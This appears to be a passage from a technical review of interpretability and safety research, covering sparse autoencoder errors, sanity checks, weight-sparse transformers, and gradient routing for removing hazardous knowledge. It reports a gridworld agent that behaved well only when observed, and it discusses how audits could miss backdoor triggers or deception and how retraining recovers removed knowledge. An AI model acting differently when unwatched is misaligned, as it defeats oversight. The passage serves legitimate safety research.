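An SAE's error can be partly predicted from the activation, which would be impossible if the error were random noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied publicly released SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000. The regressions explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length and 15% to 72% of the variation in the error vector itself, averaged over its coordinates.

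An SAE's error vector is predictable if, for example, the SAE ignores one direction completely. The error is then the part of each activation along that direction, which a linear map can calculate exactly. Engels and colleagues conclude that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces. If the regressions had only been correcting for shrunken latents, the predicted error would have pointed in nearly the same direction as the activation, but the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

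Nonlinear error is the part that the regression can't predict. New SAEs trained on this part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for SAEs trained on the predictable part, and their latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Both kinds of error affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size. The differences between them are modest, though, and "nonlinear" means only that one linear regression failed, which doesn't show that the remainder consists of nonlinear concepts.

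Text that is hard for a small SAE to reconstruct is usually hard for a larger one too. Comparing SAEs of different sizes is therefore a weak check, because they may all omit the same thing.

### Latents that are active much of the time

The dictionary does include some components that are always relevant. SAEs are supposed to learn latents that are rarely active, but many have some that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. These dense latents are hard to label from examples, and researchers have suspected that they are a training failure.

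Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this suspicion on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents either.

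Several kinds turned out to have a recognizable function:

- Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or document, which is relevant to almost every prediction.
- Some raise or lower the scores of many tokens that begin with the same letter.
- One pair affects how confident the model is in its next token. Removing it changed the spread of the output probabilities, mainly through the model's normalization step.
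- Some seem to follow whichever topic is current. In one text a pair distinguished facts about casinos from a search for a buyer, and in another it distinguished healthcare from a press conference.

The last kind is a problem for anyone who gives each latent a fixed label. Sun and colleagues steered the model with such pairs and asked a language model judge which of the two latents' examples each continuation resembled. The judge found the answer unclear in about 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

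Dense latents often come in pairs that point in opposite directions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) explains these pairs as a consequence of the SAE's training objective. A latent's strength can't be negative, so the SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. This is compatible with the retraining experiment, because the dense direction is still a property of the model even though the SAE splits it into two latents.

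### When the sparsity limit is too strict

Researchers usually treat L0, the number of active latents, as a tradeoff in which fewer latents give a simpler description but a larger error. Setting L0 too low also changes what the latents mean. Suppose a model represents "wine" and "France" along perpendicular directions of length 1. Out of 100 texts, 10 mention only wine, 10 only France, 20 both and 60 neither. An SAE has two latents and can activate only one per text. One possible dictionary has a latent for each concept. Another has a wine latent and a latent that points halfway between the two concepts.

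| Texts | Number | Squared error per text, correct dictionary | Squared error per text, mixed dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only wine | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Only France | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total error** | 100 | **20** | **5** |

The mixed dictionary has a quarter of the correct dictionary's error, so training favors it. If the SAE could activate both latents at once, the correct dictionary would have no error, and training would favor it instead.

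Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found the same effect in synthetic data with 50 known concepts, of which an average of 11 were present at a time. When L0, the number of active latents, was limited to 5, a trained SAE mixed the concepts and had an average squared error of 2.73. An SAE built from the true directions had an error of 4.88 under the same limit, so the standard comparison of error at equal sparsity would have favored the incorrect SAE. They also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum, so gradient descent will move away from it.

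Concepts that rarely occur together also get mixed, but with a negative sign. A latent for French poetry might include a small amount of "not Harry Potter". Steering with that latent would subtract some of the Harry Potter direction, and subtracting it may not correspond to anything the model has learned to represent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this partly explains disappointing results from steering.

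A limit on active latents that is too high also causes mixing, though many latents stayed correct in the synthetic tests. Training that began with too high a limit and lowered it still reached the right dictionary, but training that began with too low a limit did not fully recover. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, sparse probes worked best with about 200 active latents, while many public SAEs have fewer than 100. The best value isn't sharply defined. A limit of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others.

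### Controls with random networks and random directions

Standard tests often fail to detect such faults. In automated interpretability scoring, one language model describes a latent from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to SAEs for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to SAEs for versions of those models with randomized weights. In many settings, especially with larger models, the trained and randomized models had similar scores. Scores were near chance in a control that used the trained model but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

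One explanation is that a random network preserves some of the structure of its input. Words are already sparse, since any given word is absent from most positions, and a latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe. Latents from random networks responded mostly to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range. An SAE can describe a random network accurately, so a high score doesn't show that the SAE has found anything the network learned.

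SAEs distinguish trained models from random ones more clearly in chess, perhaps because useful concepts there don't correspond to single moves. Shi and colleagues report a study that tested whether SAE latents from a model trained on lists of moves could reconstruct the board. SAEs scored 0.85 on the trained model and 0.01 on a random one. Linear probes on the trained model scored 0.98, so the SAEs missed some information that the model contained.

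Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized part of the SAE instead. In one control, they fixed the latents' directions at random. In another, they let training adjust each direction but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at or above 0.8. The controls' main scores were close to those of fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probes that use one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

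The 0.8 limit still allows a lot of learning, because a latent that starts perpendicular to a concept's direction can end up with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it. Fully fixed directions did worse on several tests. They explained 58% of the variance in one comparison, against 85% for the trained SAE and 79% for the adjustable control. On editing, they scored 0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74. However, they matched the trained SAE's 0.70 on single-latent probing in one setting. With over 70,000 latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

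Other tests do distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones. Shi and colleagues report that fixed random directions did much worse than trained ones at controlling how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence. Outside language, *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that trained SAEs reconstructed numerical descriptions of places on Earth better than every baseline at every sparsity level. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as proof that SAEs learn nothing.

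Their synthetic experiment provides stronger evidence. They combined 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with some concepts much more common than others. Four sparse autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all from the most common concepts. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. A rare but dangerous concept would be among those most likely to be missed.

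### Whether a sparse code is unique

Even a perfect reconstruction may not identify the concepts a model uses. For a fixed dictionary, one condition for a unique code involves the spark, the smallest number of dictionary directions that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that if the spark is greater than 2m, each activation has at most one exact code with m or fewer active latents. If there were two, subtracting one from the other would show that some set of at most 2m directions is linearly dependent, contradicting the definition of the spark.

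Real reconstructions are approximate, so the directions also have to be sufficiently distinct. A theorem by Donoho and Elad from 2003 guarantees uniqueness for exact codes if the number of active latents is below

½ (1 + 1/μ)

where μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. If μ is 0.1, the guarantee covers only five active latents, far fewer than most SAEs use. Codes with more active latents may still be unique in practice, since the theorem allows for the worst case. But *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that little is known about whether the dictionaries SAEs learn meet such conditions. It adds that an SAE's simple encoder may not find the right code even if the dictionary is correct.

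An SAE also has to learn the dictionary, and *Position* (2025) states that this requires data with sufficiently varied combinations of concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two concepts that always occur together. For example, if deception and money appeared only together in the training text, one latent could represent both, and an auditor might label it "money" without noticing that it also represents deception.

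Retraining with a different random seed is a practical test of uniqueness. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on part of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs, which did best in the synthetic experiment, varied more between seeds than SAEs with an L1 penalty. Agreement can be much higher in small dictionaries. Shi and colleagues cite a pair of SAEs with 3,072 latents each, in which 94% of one SAE's latents closely matched a latent in the other.

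In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in text. But they aren't necessarily noise, because together they covered similar subspaces in each run, much as different pairs of axes can describe the same flat map. This is only partly reassuring for an auditor, because a backdoor's trigger phrase would also be a rare surface pattern. Barez and colleagues recommend treating an SAE's latents as one valid approximate description among several, and reporting how many reappear with other seeds.

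### How a behavior can be missing from the list

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives a simple model of how sparsity can hide a spread-out process. In the model, an activation has a stable component along one direction and random variation along many others. Suppose the stable component has size 1 and the variation has a typical total length of 1, spread evenly over 400 perpendicular directions, so that its typical size along each is 0.05. If an SAE has a latent for each direction and discards values below 0.2, it will keep the stable component and almost none of the variation. If it instead keeps the 20 largest values, it will capture about 27% of the variation's squared length, but through a different set of latents each time. An auditor would see one dependable latent, although half of the activation's squared length is in the variation.

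The example depends on the 400 values varying independently. If a behavior always changed them in the same proportions, it would be a single direction, and one latent could represent it. The risk is greatest for behaviors that take a different form in each context.

A component that is always active can also be missing because most SAEs add a fixed bias vector to every reconstruction. This bias can account for a constant shift in the activations, like the one that narrow fine-tuning can produce, without any latent activating. Someone who reads only the latents would not see the shift.

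There is good evidence that models use what SAEs leave out. The error of the crosscoders trained on Gemma 2 2B contained much of the chat model's behavior. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which removing the SAE errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the circuit being studied. In another study, 39% of the weighted influence from input to output in an 18-layer model passed through error terms. These experiments measured general performance and simple tasks, so they don't show that dangerous behaviors tend to be in the error. But they do show that the error matters, so an auditor who finds no suspicious latent should also test the error, for example with probes or by checking whether the behavior being audited persists when the model runs on the reconstruction alone.

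### Larger and better dictionaries

Larger dictionaries do leave less out. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues give Engels and colleagues' fitted formula for the unexplained share of variance:

0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^−0.317

This gives about 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. For a billion, far beyond the sizes tested, it would still give 19%. Engels and colleagues found that in the middle layers they studied most closely, greater width mainly reduced the linearly predictable error, while the rest of the error stayed about constant at a given sparsity. In some other layers, the rest of the error also fell slightly. The 18.6% floor is an extrapolation for one family of SAEs, not a proven limit on all sparse descriptions.

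Greater width can also make the latents worse. In a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs that Shi and colleagues review, going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and interpretability scores for every design, but worsened feature absorption for every design except Matryoshka. Dorrell shows theoretically that as an SAE becomes extremely wide, its best dictionary assigns a separate latent to each direction in which there is data. Such a dictionary would give excellent reconstruction but would amount to a list of examples.

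Changes to the training data and objective look more promising. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text only. These SAEs left a smaller error than general-purpose ones, and less of it was linearly predictable, which suggests that they had learned concepts the general ones missed. *ReSAE* (2026) removes a linearly predictable component of the activations before training the SAE. Replacing activations at several layers of Pythia 1.4B at once disrupted the model's predictions less with this method than with ordinary SAEs, although the method explained less of the variance. Sparse replacements for MLP blocks have also improved. In the 18-layer model, letting latents contribute to several layers raised the share of influence that passed through latents from 37% to 61%.

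Engels and colleagues kept an SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with a slower search for a good code for each input. This reduced the unexplained share by 3% to 5% but hardly changed its nonlinear part.

These improvements are averages over ordinary or specialized text, and an audit may use other kinds of text. Dorrell derived conditions that an optimal sparse dictionary must satisfy and checked real SAEs against them. The SAEs met the conditions on their own training data but increasingly failed them as the data became less similar. Auditors often use unusual prompts to bring out rare behavior, so they need to measure the error on those prompts instead of relying on the SAE's published average.

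## Models trained to be sparse or localized

A sparse description of an ordinary model leaves an error partly because nothing in training made the model sparse. Researchers can instead train models to be sparse or localized. Some force nearly all the weights to be zero, which makes small circuits easier to isolate. Others let text on one subject update only a reserved part of the network, which they can later delete. Both approaches work in small models. Sparse weights require 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, while reserving part of a network requires far less. Neither result shows that ordinary models are sparse or localized.

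### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually kept fewer entries, until about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many coordinates.

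Weight sparsity also gives the residual stream a preferred basis, whereas the choice of basis is arbitrary in an ordinary model. Rotating the axes of a weight-sparse model would generally fill its matrices with nonzero entries, violating the limit on nonzero weights.

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers train a mask that either keeps each node, such as a neuron or an attention channel, or fixes its output at its average over the pretraining data. The training jointly minimizes the error on the task and the size of the circuit, measured as the number of nonzero weights, or edges, between the remaining nodes. Averaged over 20 simple tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

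One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP block responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative activation for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each.

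Pruning may find a circuit that solves the task differently from the full model, because the mask is optimized only for accuracy and small size. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results and presents evidence that the circuits do not match the models' true computations. In contrast, Gao and colleagues found that deleting only a circuit's nodes from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task. They also used one circuit to predict a new failure. The circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The full model did fail on long lists, which is good evidence for that circuit but not for the pruning method in general.

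### The cost of sparse weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. One reason is that training computes a gradient for every weight, including those it then sets to zero. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, training a model with 10 million nonzero weights means computing gradients for 10 billion weights.

Making the weights sparser at a fixed total size shrinks the circuits but worsens the model's predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed shrinks the circuits and improves predictions, since the nonzero weights can be placed in more positions and each neuron has fewer connections. But keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult, and Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones.

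*Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of scaling, but it limits how many MLP neurons are active rather than how many weights are nonzero. It reports a power law relating width, sparsity and loss, under which a moderate increase in width can make up for extreme sparsity. Its main model's neurons scored 0.866 for automated interpretability. Heap and colleagues' tests on random networks give reason for caution about such scores, though *Sparse Transformer* also reports compact, human-readable circuits.

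### Links to ordinary models

Sparse models would be more useful if researchers could use them to explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a four-layer sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. They replaced the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark with its signal for a single one, then translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to output a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect.

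Each bridge works like a sparse autoencoder (SAE) whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so an imperfect translation reintroduces reconstruction error. The researchers call these results preliminary.

Dense models of similar ability also failed on the long lists, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way, although other counting methods could also fail on long lists. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons in language models are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and they use neurons to trace circuits without training a dictionary. Their finding is compatible with the sixteenfold difference in circuit size, because they compare two descriptions of the same model, while Gao and colleagues compare two models.

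The difference between sparse and dense models is clearer for single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. Ordinary training may thus produce some sparse circuits, but there is little evidence that it produces individually interpretable weights.

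### Gradient routing

Gradient routing controls which weights learn from which text. In its simplest form, a training example x changes a weight by

−η · m(x) · g

where g is the weight's gradient, η is the learning rate, and m(x) is 1 if the example may update that weight and 0 if it may not. The whole network still helps to predict the text.

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained a 303-million-parameter model that, in most of its layers, could learn to predict "California" through only one coordinate of the residual stream. After training, that coordinate also aligned with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", though the researchers had not restricted how the model learned those words. They call this absorption. Once the part of the model reserved for a subject helps to predict it, that part also reduces the error on unlabeled text about the subject,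 so the other weights have less to learn.

Absorption is the main advantage over data filtering, which removes only labeled text from training. Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mentioned forests or trees. When some of those stories had no label, deleting the reserved neurons removed more of this ability than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories.

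The damage was greater in a model with 0.7 billion parameters, where the researchers routed 20 words related to virology. Deleting the reserved neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general text, so the immediate damage was not selective. The researchers then briefly trained the model on general text and retrained it on two virology examples, which is a very weak attack. After that, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology text but only 0.03 higher on general text.

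Researchers also used gradient routing to localize a behavior. They trained an agent in a gridworld where it could reach a diamond, which they wanted, or a ghost, which they did not. They could see which one it had reached in only some episodes. Ordinary training produced an agent that avoided ghosts when observed and went to nearby ghosts when not. Gradient routing assigned reaching diamonds and reaching ghosts to separate modules, and the researchers then ran only the diamond module. With 5% of squares observed, this did about as well as other methods did with 30%.

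### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking, in work with Anthropic. It masks the gradients of the weights directly. The earlier version masked the gradients of activations, which also disturbed learning in the rest of the network. For each transformer block in a 254-million-parameter model, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology, then trained on English Wikipedia:

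| Training text | Weights used to predict it | Weights it can update |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | All | Reserved only |
| Labeled as other subjects | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero and measured the result as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means ordinary training on all the data would reach the same loss with 38% less compute. The aim is a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else.

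| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge | Steps of retraining to restore biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |
| Filter out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Filter out biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |

The filtered models did better on general knowledge than models trained ordinarily because the freed compute was used to train them on more general text. Masking removed the most biology knowledge, but only slightly more than the simpler filter, and it removed much more knowledge of related subjects. Shilov and colleagues instead emphasize that masking left less biology knowledge than either filter at any given level of other knowledge.

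Retraining undid RMU, a method applied after ordinary training, in only 50 steps. After masking, it took 350 steps and 92 million tokens of biology text, about two-thirds of the biology in the original dataset. But masking removed some of the knowledge less deeply than filtering did. The masked model at first relearned biology faster than a filtered model that had been stopped early to match its general knowledge, and the two curves converged only later.

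Masking worked well despite missing labels in a smaller test, where it was used to remove Spanish from a bilingual model with 64 million parameters. When 144 million tokens of Spanish text (20% of the total) were unlabeled, the final model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabeled text leaked into the remaining weights, whereas all of it would have with filtering. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

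### Scaling to 5 billion parameters

A developer might want to keep the reserved knowledge available to vetted users. The biology model was poorly suited to this because it had an 85% compute penalty on biology even with its reserved weights in place. Looser masking lowered the penalty to 30%, and deleting the reserved weights then raised it to 88%.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed GRAM for this purpose. It adds a small MLP module to each layer for each sensitive subject. Virology text, for example, always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared weights. The team trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a stand-in for specialized code.

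Each model's score was its compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. In the experiment on children's stories, when the reserved subjects never updated the shared weights, the ratios were 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on removed subjects. When they always did, the ratios were 0.97 and 0.89. Isolation therefore worsens performance on general stories, because the shared weights also benefit from the sensitive text.

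GRAM removed subjects about as effectively as data filtering at every size, and it needed one training run instead of several. When every text had a label, training a model on filtered data and then adding a LoRA adapter for each subject worked about as well, so gradient routing was not essential to this result. GRAM did better when half the labels were missing. Its ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. But the researchers removed labels at random. If a classifier always misses the same kind of dangerous text, the right module may have no labeled examples of it.

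The reserved part is localized but not sparse. In the 800-million-parameter model, each subject's modules have 49 million parameters in total. A developer can delete them, but there are too many to interpret one by one. The researchers chose where to put the modules, so their location isn't evidence of where ordinary training would have stored virology.

### Whether a removed capability can re-form

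Deleting a module would achieve little if the rest of the model could infer the same knowledge from general text. Cloud and colleagues note that much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. It also says that Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model.

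The experiments give this objection some support. In the experiments on children's stories, even a filtered model that had never seen a subject had a compute ratio of 0.78 on it. GRAM's ratio on removed subjects was about 0.7 in a 200-million-parameter model trained on the realistic data. These figures overstate the remaining knowledge, because most words in a virology paper are ordinary English. In Roland and colleagues' sample sentences, deleting a module raised the loss mainly on specialist words such as "viral" and "fission". A user can also supply missing knowledge in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is.

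The best evidence against the objection is that the gap between filtered and ordinary models grew with scale. In the scaling experiment, the filtered models were trained on general text and virology but none of the other three subjects. The larger they were, the further they fell behind ordinary models of the same size in those three subjects. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on every subject mainly by learning general features of language, while larger ones also learn specialist knowledge they can't get from general text.

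Larger models also recovered less when the researchers retrained them on removed subjects, but this comparison is less informative because the attack always used about 0.5 million tokens per subject. That was about 22% of the subject's original data for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. An attacker with more data would recover more.

All of these ratios compare a model with an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues caution that bigger models are still better, in absolute terms, at the capabilities that were removed. A large model without its cybersecurity module could know more about cybersecurity than a small model that has one. The experiments measured how well models predict text, so they don't show whether a model with its module deleted could still help someone carry out a dangerous task.
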